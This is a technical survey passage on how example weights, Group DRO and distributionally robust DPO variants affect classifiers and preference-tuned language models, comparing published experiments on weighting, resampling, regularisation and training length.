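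The weights may have had nothing to change in the photograph experiment, because each photograph really shows a cat or a dog and the right answers are the same under any weighting. Byrd and Lipton therefore flipped 5% of the training labels in each class. With unlimited data, and with cat labels given 64 times the weight of dog labels, the ideal classifier would then call every photograph a cat. A photograph of a dog would have the label "cat" 5% of the time, so the ideal predicted probability of "dog" would be only $0.95/(0.95 + 0.05 \times 64)$, or 23%.

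The network did not do this, and the share of dogs again hardly depended on the weights. It had few enough labels that it could memorize all of them, including the wrong ones. The same could happen with preference data that have one label per pair, even when people disagree a lot.

These results all concern which side of the boundary an input falls on, not how confident the network is. DPO also depends on the size of the margin, so two preference-tuned models trained with different weights could still differ even if the weights' effect on the boundary fades.

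### What weights do early in training

Weights affect which distinctions a network learns first. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 training images each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 and separate common from rare digits by step 150, but it took until step 183 to tell the two rare digits apart. With weights inversely proportional to each digit's number of images, it learned all three distinctions by about step 70. Accuracy on new images of the rare digits also rose much earlier.

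The weights would give a large benefit if this run were stopped at step 100, but a much smaller one at step 200. Weights help for longer when the data are more unbalanced, as the square-root rule in the paper's mathematical model implies.

The difficulty of the task matters too. When 0 and 1 were the rare digits, weighted training classified them correctly almost from the start, but rare 2s and 3s took longer. Zhao and Thrampoulidis suggest that 0 and 1 are easier to tell apart. A good stopping time for one dataset may therefore be poor for another, even with the same weights and class sizes.

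Byrd and Lipton trained networks on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, gave one class a different weight from the rest, and used the same weights to score test accuracy. Weighting improved this score early on, but the improvement disappeared as training continued. Some networks took up to 200 epochs to settle, whereas an earlier study that had used weights successfully on the same dataset trained for only 10.

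### Why an L2 penalty works and dropout does not

An L2 penalty adds the sum of the squared parameters, times a constant, to the loss. Byrd and Lipton set the constant to 0.001, and the example weights still affected the share of images classified as dogs after 1,000 epochs. Developers often treat dropout, which switches off a random half of the hidden units at each training step, as interchangeable with an L2 penalty, but it did not preserve the effect.

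A single example with weight $w$ and margin $m$ is enough to see why the penalty works. With the exponential loss, training minimizes

$$w\,e^{-m} + \frac{\lambda}{2}m^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w\,e^{-m} = \lambda m$$

The left side of the second equation is the push to increase the margin, and the right side is the penalty's pull against it. As the margin grows, the push weakens and the pull gets stronger, so they balance at a finite margin. The table gives the final margins for weights of 8 and 1.

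| Penalty $\lambda$ | Margin, weight 8 | Margin, weight 1 | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 5.4 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 3.21 | 1.75 | 1.8 | 1.47 |
| 0.001 | 7.04 | 5.25 | 1.3 | 1.79 |
| Toward 0 | infinite | infinite | 1 | 2.08 |

Dividing the balance equation for one weight by the equation for the other shows that the logarithm of the ratio between the margins, plus the gap between them, always equals $\log 8$. Under a strong penalty, most of that total comes from the ratio, which changes the direction of a linear model's parameters and therefore its answers on new inputs. Under a weak penalty, most of it comes from a constant gap, which matters less as the margins grow. This is why Zhai and colleagues found that a penalty preserves the effect of weights only if it leaves substantial training error.

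Early stopping has nearly the same effect as the penalty. Without a penalty, the margin in this toy case is $\log(1+wt)$ at time $t$. Stopping at $t = 1/\lambda$ gives ratios of 1.8 for $\lambda = 0.1$ and 1.3 for $\lambda = 0.001$, which match the penalty's ratios to one decimal place.

Dropout does not penalize large margins. Once a network classifies every example correctly with half its units missing, it can still reduce its loss by scaling up its parameters, so the effect of per-example weights fades as it would without dropout.

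Byrd and Lipton's main complaint is that the strength of the weighting depends on both the weight and the penalty, and they know of no principled way to set the penalty, or the stopping time, to produce the intended effect. For the first margin to be exactly twice the second, a weight of 8 requires $\lambda = 0.18$, while a weight of 3 requires $\lambda = 1.64$, about nine times as much. Developers normally choose the weight from facts about the data, such as how rare a group is, but choose the penalty to prevent overfitting.

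With a penalty, the overall scale of the weights also matters, because the solution depends on them only through $w/\lambda$. Weights of 8 and 1 have the same relative emphasis as weights of 1 and 1/8, but at $\lambda = 0.1$ the first pair gives a ratio of 1.8 and the second gives 2.7. Rescaling the weights to average 1 before comparing runs therefore affects the solution as well as the step size.

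The effect of batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network using their average and spread over each batch, is harder to explain. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, residual networks, a deeper type of image network, still responded to the weights after 1,000 epochs with batch normalization but not without it. The rescaling might act like a penalty because it makes the size of the parameters irrelevant in every layer except the last. But the last layer's parameters still grew large, so this can't fully explain the result. Language models generally use other kinds of normalization. BERT uses layer normalization, and the effect of the example weights still faded.

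### A replication with mixed results

Vo repeated the cat and dog experiment in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), using the same network design with momentum and a lower learning rate. Vo tested seven weightings from 128:1 to 1:128, with three runs of each, and trained for 500 epochs. The share of images classified as dogs converged to one half for all weightings by about epoch 230. An L2 penalty again preserved some of the effect, and dropout did not.

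Vo also compared two models on points that form two interlocking crescents. No straight line can separate the crescents, so logistic regression has to misclassify some points. After 10,000 epochs, its boundary still depended on the weights. A small neural network could separate the crescents completely and ended with the same predictions under every weighting. Both results match the earlier theory.

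The results differ for unbalanced data. Vo removed images until one class was up to 16 times as large as the other, then weighted the loss to compensate. The weights did not correct the imbalance, as Byrd and Lipton had also found, and adding an L2 penalty made no difference. If the penalty generally preserves the effect of weights, it should have helped here. Vo suggests that the different sizes of the training sets may be responsible. Or the network may have had too few images of the rare class to learn what they had in common, which no weight can fix. With three runs per setting and one penalty strength, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

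On unbalanced crescents, by contrast, weights helped even the neural network, and the benefit remained after 10,000 epochs. The unweighted network may not have finished fitting the rare class by then, since in some runs it assigned the whole plane to the common class. The number of epochs is therefore a poor guide to whether the effect of weights should have faded, because the rate of learning and dataset size also matter.

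In a final experiment, Vo changed the mix of cats and dogs within a larger class of animals. The results are uninformative because all the networks had a validation accuracy of about 50% at telling animals from vehicles, which is no better than guessing.

### Removing, copying and weighting examples

Unlike weighting, removing training examples had a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class, the trained network assigned more images to the other class, and weighting the loss did not undo this. They suggest discarding examples from the larger class instead of weighting, at least when the dataset is large enough.

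This advice depends on the network being able to fit its training data. *Thumb on the Scale* analyses a case where it can't, because training updates only the last layer and there are fewer usable dimensions than examples. Let $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ be the shares of the rare and common classes, and $\delta$ the number of dimensions per training example. For a squared loss and classes that form round Gaussian clusters, the weight on the rare class that gives both classes the same error rate is

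$$\tilde\rho = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta}$$

The first term is the usual weight, the ratio of the class sizes. If the rare class is 20% of the data, that weight is 4. With one dimension for every five examples, the correct weight is 7, and it grows without limit as $\delta$ approaches 0.4. Beyond that point, no weight can equalize the errors. So the effect of weights weakens gradually as a model gets larger relative to its data, well before the model can fit every example.

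Discarding examples does worse here than weighting them. In the paper's synthetic example, which uses these numbers, its formulas give an error rate of 5.5% for both classes with the correct weight, but 9.1% after discarding common examples until the classes are the same size. Discarding them leaves fewer examples per dimension, so the estimate is noisier. A low-rank adapter for a language model also restricts training, but it can still have far more parameters than there are preference pairs, so it doesn't necessarily belong to this case.

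Repeating rare examples avoids throwing data away, but in small-batch training it differs from weighting in how noisy the gradients are. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, consider a group that makes up 60% of the target population but only 10% of the training data, so its importance weight is 6. If training draws one example per step, weighting produces a gradient from this group in one of every ten steps on average, at six times its normal size. Resampling produces a normal-sized gradient from the group in six of every ten steps. The group's average gradient per step is the same under both methods, but its average squared gradient is 3.6 times the normal squared gradient with weighting and 0.6 times with resampling.

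The extra noise can change where training ends up. In one of their examples, a one-parameter model has a loss with two valleys. The underrepresented group produces the deeper valley and the other group the shallower one, and each group has a gradient only in its own valley. With a learning rate of 0.5, each weighted step from the underrepresented group multiplies the distance to the bottom of the deeper valley by $1 - 0.5 \times 6 = -2$, so the parameter jumps to the other side and lands twice as far away. After a few jumps it reaches the shallower valley, where the steps are small, and stays there. With resampling, a step from the underrepresented group halves the distance instead.

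For this loss, resampling is stable at learning rates up to 2, while weighting is stable only up to 2 divided by the weight, or 0.33. A lower learning rate solves the problem here, but in a variant with V-shaped valleys, a weighted run escaped from the deeper valley even at a learning rate of 0.12. Preference tuning is less prone to this problem, partly because its batches contain many pairs, but very large importance weights could still cause it.

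An and colleagues also compared the methods on real data. They trained a small network with Adam for five epochs to predict which bank customers would open a deposit account. Refusals outnumbered acceptances by about eight to one. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, was 0.928 without correction, 0.931 with weighting and 0.952 with resampling. Part of resampling's advantage may come from extra training. Repeating the rare examples makes the dataset almost 80% larger, so if an epoch was one pass over the enlarged dataset, the resampled run took many more steps.

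In *Upsample or Upweight?*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by comparing the methods after equal numbers of steps. They trained models to translate English into Czech, with 56 million sentence pairs, and into Romanian, with 600,000. In one setting, they drew Romanian pairs about 29% of the time instead of 1%, which corresponds to a weight of 27. The size of the gradient varied more from batch to batch with weighting than with resampling (variance 2.25 against 0.62), and resampling converged faster in every setting they tried. Given enough steps, both methods reached the same validation loss.

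Faster convergence also brought earlier overfitting. In a second experiment, with French in place of Czech, the model trained with strong resampling overfitted the Romanian data before it had finished learning French. Li and colleagues therefore propose to resample heavily at first and then return to the natural proportions. They tested this on eight languages, with 30,000 steps in each phase. After the second phase, translation into the languages with the least data was still 3.1 points better on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, than with natural proportions throughout. Translation into the languages with the most data was 0.2 points worse.

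### Reweighting in a short fine-tuning run

Fine-tuning a language model usually combines several of these conditions, with few passes over the data, small batches and Adam. Wang, Baghershahi and colleagues (2026), in *Filter-then-Weight*, studied reweighting in this setting, though for instruction tuning, which trains on good answers instead of preference pairs. They trained a low-rank adapter for Llama-3.2-1B on 5% of about 270,000 examples and tested it on TyDiQA, a set of questions in 11 languages.

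Their method chooses new weights at every step. It keeps 8 of 32 candidate examples, then gives each a weight of zero or more so that the weighted sum of their gradients is as close as possible to a target gradient. The target comes from a few examples of the task the model should do well on. Adam rescales each parameter's gradient, so its step can point in quite a different direction from the gradient. The method therefore rescales the target gradient in the same way before it chooses the weights.

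The table gives F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, with the standard deviation over random seeds. "Top scores" keeps the 8 candidates whose gradients best match the target. "Greedy" picks them one at a time, so that each adds something the others lack.

| Selection | Adjusted for Adam | Weights | Best F1 | Final F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top scores | No | No | 47.0 ± 1.4 | 47.0 ± 1.4 |
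| Greedy | No | Yes | 46.4 ± 6.1 | 45.7 ± 5.3 |
| Top scores | Yes | No | 47.2 ± 2.6 | 46.9 ± 0.9 |
| Top scores | Yes | Yes | 48.7 ± 1.9 | 45.1 ± 1.2 |
| Greedy | Yes | Yes | 48.9 ± 1.7 | 48.7 ± 2.7 |

Wang, Baghershahi and colleagues conclude that reweighting helps if it accounts for the optimizer and hurts otherwise. The averages fit this conclusion but support it only weakly. Without the adjustment for Adam, the weighted runs scored at most 1.3 points lower than the unweighted runs, while their results varied by more than 5 points between seeds. The weighted and unweighted versions in these comparisons also select their examples differently.

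The third and fourth rows are the only two that differ solely in the weights. Between them, weighting raised the best score by 1.5 points but lowered the final score by 1.8. The paper attributes the late decline to near-duplicates among the top-scoring examples, which waste places in the batch. Whether weighting looked helpful or harmful here depended on when training stopped, even within a run that used only a twentieth of the data.

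## Does reweighting help when the test population differs from the training data?

Developers often weight preference pairs because they expect a model's users and their prompts to differ from the people and prompts in the training data. Whether the weights help depends on what differs and on whether one model can satisfy everyone.

### Three kinds of shift

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the preference on any given pair stays the same. For example, a dataset might consist mostly of homework questions, while users mostly ask about contracts. The importance weight of a pair then doesn't depend on its label, so with unlimited data, reweighting matters only if the model can't represent the preferences on both kinds of prompt.

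Under label shift, the frequency of each outcome changes, but the distribution of examples with a given outcome stays the same. Suppose every pair sets a refusal against an answer, and annotators preferred the refusal in 10% of the training pairs. If users send more dangerous requests, the refusal might be the better response in 30% of pairs. The importance weight is then $0.3/0.1 = 3$ for pairs where the refusal was preferred and $0.7/0.9 = 0.78$ for the others. Because this weight depends on the label, it raises the ideal log-odds of refusing by $\log(3/0.78) = 1.35$. For a pair on which annotators split evenly, the target probability of preferring the refusal rises from 50% to 79%. This change is intended, because the correct probability for that pair has also changed.

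Under subpopulation shift, the mix of groups differs between the training data and the test population. For example, annotators over 60 might supply 10% of the labels but make up half of the users. Giving their labels a weight of 5 and the rest a weight of 0.56 makes each group count for half of the total weight. This changes the ideal solution only if the groups differ in how often they prefer the same responses, in which case it does so even with unlimited data and a very flexible model.

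### Group DRO

Importance weights require developers to know the future population, which they rarely do. Group DRO instead prepares for the worst mix of known groups. Since the worst mix consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell_i(\theta)$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced an algorithm that adjusts the group weights $q_g$ and the model together. Each step works as follows:

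1. Pick a group $g$ at random, draw an example from it and compute the example's loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply the group's weight $q_g$ by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\eta_q$ is a small step size.
3. Divide all the group weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the model's parameters with the example's gradient, multiplied by $q_g$ and the learning rate.

The weights therefore reflect accumulated loss. If two groups' losses stayed at 1.0 and 0.2 and $\eta_q$ were 0.01, the first group's weight would be 2.2 times the second's after 100 draws from each, and 55 times after 500. If every loss falls to zero, the factor in step 2 becomes 1 and the weights stop changing. Zhai and colleagues' theorem on weights that settle then applies in the settings it covers.

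For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that some fixed set of weights gives the same solution as Group DRO, although finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. Neural networks have non-convex losses, for which such weights may not exist. In their counterexample, with two data points and one parameter, Group DRO finds a compromise with a worst loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting ends at 1.0.

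### Birds, faces and sentence pairs

The method was tested on three datasets in which a misleading cue usually predicts the label. Waterbirds contains bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds, with 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction, so the smallest group contains sentences that have such a word but still follow from the other sentence.

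The image networks and BERT started from pretrained parameters. Under standard settings, training lasted 300 epochs on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI. The strong L2 penalty was 10,000 times the usual one on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. Early stopping ended training after one epoch on the image datasets and three on MultiNLI. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group.

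| Dataset | Training | Unweighted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong L2 penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

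Under standard training, both methods classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly, even in the worst group. Group DRO therefore had almost no training loss to redistribute, and it gained less than one point on CelebA and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, however, it gained 17 points even though both networks had fitted every training image, an exception the paper doesn't discuss. Batch normalization preserved the effect of weights in Byrd and Lipton's residual networks, but it can't fully explain the Waterbirds gain because the CelebA network used it too.

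The regularized rows exaggerate the benefit, because regularization made unweighted training worse. After one epoch on Waterbirds (about 37 steps), the unweighted network still relied heavily on the background. A fairer comparison tunes the penalty and stopping time separately for each method. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was then 63.7% for unweighted training, 88.0% for drawing every group equally often and 91.4% for Group DRO. On CelebA, it was 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 2.0 points on CelebA and 3.5 on Waterbirds.

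On MultiNLI, equal sampling lowered worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 64.8%, while Group DRO raised it to 77.7%. Equal sampling corrects for group size, but smaller groups are not necessarily harder. At every penalty strength tested, BERT's worst-group accuracy was similar to or worse than with no penalty, so only early stopping helped it.

Even a regularized model can overfit small groups. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group but by only 1.0 point in the largest. Adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss before picking the worst group makes training focus more on small groups. With a tuned $C$, this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

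Group DRO can work even when the groups are inexact. When the CelebA groups were defined by lipstick as a stand-in for sex, along with four irrelevant traits such as glasses, it still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original groups. This is important for preference data because developers often know little about their annotators.

### Why a larger model can do worse

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) weighted each group by the inverse of its share of the training data and kept those weights fixed while varying the size of the model. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while networks wide enough to fit all the training data had errors above 60%. On Waterbirds, a model with 90 features had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while every model that fitted all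 the training data had an error of at least 42.4%. Average error fell as model size increased on both datasets.

They explain this by how many examples a model has to memorize. Suppose the longer response wins in 90% of preference pairs because annotators usually like detail. A large model could learn "longer is better" and memorize the other 10%. A small model can't memorize that many exceptions, and if they have large weights, ignoring them raises the training loss a lot, so it has to learn what makes a response good. Raising the weight of the exceptions doesn't change how many there are, so the large model can still easily memorize them.

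Simulations with 3,000 points support this account. When 90% of the points followed the misleading cue, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while very large models had about 55%. A large model did best when noise replaced the cue, and also when half of the points contradicted the cue.

Deleting examples from the larger groups has a similar effect to the second change. Once the groups are equal in size, the cue is wrong as often as it is right, so relying on it doesn't reduce how much the model has to memorize. On the image datasets, a large model trained on less than 5% of the data, with the groups balanced, performed about as well as a small weighted model trained on all of it. However, the large model no longer benefits from the deleted data, which a developer who mainly wants good average performance would probably keep.

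### Benchmarks

Specialised methods have done less well in broader comparisons. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, which compares nine algorithms, including Group DRO, on seven datasets. With careful implementation, ordinary unweighted training matched the state of the art on all of them. The paper also argues that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings, since tuning can decide which method looks best.

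DomainBed tests models on kinds of data absent from training, such as drawings when a model has seen only photographs. Reweighting the photographs adds no information about drawings, so this result is weak evidence about rare groups that do appear in the training set. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collected shifts from real applications and found that existing methods generally failed to close the gap between performance on familiar and shifted data. Koh and Sagawa had also helped develop Group DRO, so hostility to the method can't explain the disappointing result.

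*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, in ordinary training, relying on a misleading cue can lower test loss as long as the test data resemble the training data. Some loss of average accuracy, like the 3.5 points on Waterbirds, may therefore be unavoidable when a model avoids such cues.

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also applies group DRO to reinforcement learning. In a small test on mathematics problems, a basic version raised the success rate on the worst group from 33.9% to 37.7%, with its weight concentrated on about 12 groups. A version that smoothed its loss estimates spread its weight over about 24 groups and reached 39.6%. Reinforcement learning generates new responses throughout training, so memorizing a fixed set of answers is less of a danger than in DPO.

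### Five countries

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues applied Group DRO to preference pairs in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024). They drew pairs from the whole dataset and divided each pair's loss by its group's share of the data, so that a large group didn't gain weight just because it appeared more often. The rest of the update is the same as in Group DRO.

Their main experiment fine-tuned Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, to guard against a change in the mix of countries. For each question, the country's most popular answer was the chosen response, and a random alternative was the rejected one. They used the squared IPO loss and cut the learning rate whenever the validation loss stopped improving, until training converged after three to five hours. Regularization came from IPO's finite target for each margin, the validation-based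 learning rate cuts and the AdamW optimizer. Group weighting improved the worst country's loss and accuracy, averaged over five seeds, and narrowed the gap between countries.

It is hard to tell how large or reliable the accuracy gain is because each country's test set contained only about 31 to 71 questions. At 70% accuracy, the standard error would be 5 to 8 percentage points, and averaging over seeds may remove only part of it.

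Ramesh and colleagues suggest that reweighting helped because the original model was worse at predicting answers from the second and fifth groups, which the method gave extra weight. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data of all, so scarce data doesn't seem to explain the gain. Conflicting preferences probably don't explain it either. Every prompt named the country, so a model could learn that Nigerians favour one answer and Japanese people another. Within a country, the preferred answer was always the most popular one, so the labels didn't conflict.

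If the model had fitted every training pair, the theory for squared losses would predict little lasting effect from the weights. A gain therefore suggests that limited capacity or the validation-based schedule kept the model from fitting every pair. The schedule is also a confounder. The weighted run started with twice the learning rate and reduced it when the worst group's loss stopped improving, while the unweighted run reduced its rate when the average loss stopped improving. Tuning an unweighted run for the worst group might have recovered some of the gain.

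### Weighting pairs by their loss

Distributionally robust DPO minimizes the loss on the worst population within a chosen distance of the training data, so it doesn't need groups. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) developed two versions in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*. The Wasserstein version, WDPO, penalizes a loss that changes sharply when the input changes slightly, instead of weighting the pairs. The Kullback-Leibler version, KLDPO, gives pair $i$ a weight proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$, where a smaller $\tau$ means stronger weighting.

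KLDPO's weights can be extreme. With $\tau = 0.005$, the value used for some models, a pair gets about 485 million times the weight of another pair whose loss is just 0.1 lower. Each update then comes mostly from the pairs with the highest loss in the batch.

These weights also change the ideal solution, because the loss depends on which response won. In the notation of the invariance proof, the ratio of the two weights satisfies $\log(w_a/w_b) = -u/\tau$. Putting this into the log-odds formula gives

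$$u^* = \frac{\tau}{1+\tau}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, the target for a 90% preference falls to 55%. KLDPO therefore makes a model less confident wherever annotators disagree, even if the test population matches the training data.

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on noisy preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then shifted the evaluation towards anger. DPO's performance fell sharply, while both robust versions remained stable and outperformed it under the shift. This may be partly because the robust versions had learned a weaker preference for fear, so the change in preference hurt them less.

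In another experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-1B for four epochs on mixtures of two quality scores, such as truthfulness and complexity. They evaluated it on five scores, three of them new, and both methods beat DPO on all five. These experiments test changes in what people prefer but don't divide people into groups, so they don't measure a worst-group gain.

A third experiment measured general ability after two epochs, when early stopping worked best for DPO. For Llama-3.1-8B, KLDPO scored up to 75% on instruction following and 24% on hard mathematics, compared with 62% and 3% for DPO. Its score on multi-step reasoning fell from 44% to 36% or lower. The DPO run may have been unusually poor. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) trained the same model with ordinary DPO for one epoch on different responses, and it scored 75.4% and 19.5% on the first two tests. KLDPO may therefore have avoided damage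 from the first DPO run rather than prepared the model for a new population. Longer training did not cause that damage, at least for the 1B model, whose scores barely changed between two and six epochs.

Other robust versions target different changes. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) guards against new prompts, while *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) limits its protection to uncertain preferences. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduces Dr. DPO, a one-line change to DPO's code meant for unreliable data. Dr. DPO gives less weight to pairs with a high loss, whereas KLDPO gives them more. A high loss can mean that the label is wrong or that the pair comes from a group the model serves badly, and the loss alone doesn't show which.

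### Group weights on their own

Jian and Yang's method combines three protections, which they also tested separately. The first raises the weights of groups with high loss, but keeps the weights within a set distance of the groups' original shares. The second slightly changes each prompt's numerical representation in the direction that raises the loss most. The third adds $\rho$ times the margin to the loss when the margin is positive. For those pairs, this is equivalent to using a soft label that gives the reversed preference a weight of $\rho$.

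One experiment sorted short emotional texts into six groups by similarity and changed the mix of groups at test time. The table gives worst-group accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

| Method | Original mix | Changed mix |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.8% | 76.2% |
| Group weights only | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| Margin term only | 78.3% | 78.0% |
| Changed prompts only | 83.8% | 80.4% |
| All three | 85.1% | 81.7% |

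Group weights alone added 0.6 points under the changed mix. For Llama-3.2-1B, they lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.05 points. Nearly all of Qwen's improvement appeared when training changed the prompts, and the full method gained more under the original mix than under the changed one. The method therefore seems to improve generalization overall, with no special benefit for a shifted population.

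Under the changed mix, the rival methods helped Qwen but hurt Llama. WDPO raised Qwen's worst-group accuracy by 2.8 points but lowered Llama's by 2.6, while Dr. DPO raised Qwen's by 0.9 points but lowered Llama's by 3.6.

This is a weak test of group weights, though. The groups contained similar texts rather than people with different values, so one model could serve them all. The limit on how far the weights could move may also have reduced their effect.

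### Groups that disagree

Suppose 90% of labels come from a group that prefers response $a$ to $b$ 80% of the time, and 10% come from a group that prefers it only 20% of the time. If the prompt doesn't reveal the group, the model has to give both groups the same prediction. The table shows the ideal result with unlimited data.

| Training | Predicted preference for $a$ | Majority's loss | Minority's loss |
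|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 74% for both | 0.51 | 1.14 |
| Group DRO | 50% for both | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Unweighted, prompt names the group | 80% and 20% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Here the weights have a permanent effect. At $\beta = 0.1$, the unweighted model multiplies the reference model's odds of writing $a$ instead of $b$ by about 35,000, while Group DRO leaves them unchanged. Group DRO helps the minority only by making the model worse for the majority. Naming the group in the prompt is better for both, if developers know which group the user belongs to and are willing to give different people different answers.

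A group can have a high loss because its annotators disagree, even if training hasn't neglected it. If they split evenly on every pair, the group's loss can't fall below 0.69, even when the model predicts the split exactly. Group DRO would keep raising that group's weight even though the model has nothing more to learn from it. Ramesh and colleagues suggest minimizing a mixture of the average and worst-group losses, which limits this problem but requires developers to decide how much weight to give the average.

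In their simulations, two groups judged the same features by conflicting priorities, and a model with only four parameters had to fit both groups' preferences from 300 pairs. When the groups differed only in size, group-robust IPO performed exactly like fixed weights based on group size. When the groups also compared different kinds of response, the robust methods had a lower worst-group loss than the alternatives. But group-robust IPO chose worse responses for the worst-off group than unweighted IPO did, while group-robust DPO chose the best responses for that group of any method. The IPO solutions came from an exact formula, so early stopping can't explain why the weights mattered for IPO.

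The survey data would allow the same test on a language model. If the prompts left out the country's name, the same pair of answers would appear with opposite labels, and no model, however large, could fit both. Fixed country weights should then keep affecting the model's answers even after the loss has stopped falling.

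## Does preference tuning stop before the effect of weights fades?

Most preference-tuning runs probably stop before the effect of example weights fades. They usually go through the data once, whereas the classifiers for which example weights stopped mattering had trained for hundreds of epochs. Even after a long run, the weights could still affect a language model's probabilities, and therefore the responses it samples, in ways that a classifier's accuracy would not show.

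### One label per pair

Most preference datasets contain one label per pair, so the observed preference is 0% or 100% even when people disagree. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO's ideal model for such data never writes the rejected response, however strong the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The Bradley-Terry model can give a probability of 100% only if the reward gap is infinite. DPO's ideal model multiplies the reference model's odds by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and this factor is infinite when the gap is, however large $\beta$ is.

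They confirmed this on a toy problem with three responses and one label for each comparison. When the labels formed a consistent ranking, DPO moved all the probability to the top response at every $\beta$ they tried. The probability of a response that never wins goes to zero. Such responses are very common in real data, because if every response appears in only one pair, half never win.

In practice, this problem affects the two-stage method less because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its reward gaps finite. DPO has no separate reward model to regularize, and Azar and colleagues name early stopping as one remaining safeguard.

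Their own remedy is IPO, which replaces the logistic loss with

$$\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2, \qquad h = s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)$$

where $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$. A pair stops pushing once $h$ reaches $1/(2\tau)$, and it pushes back if $h$ goes any higher. A larger weight only gets a pair to this target sooner, so if the model can fit every pair, nothing like DPO's lasting gap of $\log 8$ remains.

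Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems, so *GAW-PO* had to choose its own setting for language models. It used $\tau = 0.1$, the same number as its $\beta$ for DPO, which gives IPO a target of 5 nats. At that point, DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ has a margin of only 0.5 and still pushes 76% as hard as it did at the start. The same number therefore makes IPO limit the gap between the two responses much more tightly than DPO does. However, *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO limits only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so both can still drift far from the reference model together.

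### How long do developers train?

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of openly documented models, describes DPO runs of one epoch. They use a length-normalized loss, which divides each response's log-probability ratio by the response's length (*Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, 2026). For two responses of 200 tokens each, Olmo 3's $\beta$ of 5 is therefore equivalent to an ordinary $\beta$ of 0.025. *Tulu 3* (2024) had already used the same kind of loss and a single epoch.

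*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) used similar settings for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) trained five Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters under many combinations of learning rate and $\beta$. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) trained for two epochs, which is less common. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) and *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) trained only low-rank adapters, on much smaller datasets.

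| Recipe | Preference pairs | Epochs | Peak learning rate | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3* | 150,000–260,000 | 1 | 0.07–1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5, length-normalized |
| *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* | 2,905 updates | 1 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5, length-normalized |
| Mahadik and colleagues | 258,622 | 1 | 0.08–8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.01–0.08 |
| *What Matters in Data for DPO?* | Batches of 32 | 2 | 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 |
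| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (low-rank) | 5,000 | 1 | 10 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.005–0.5 |
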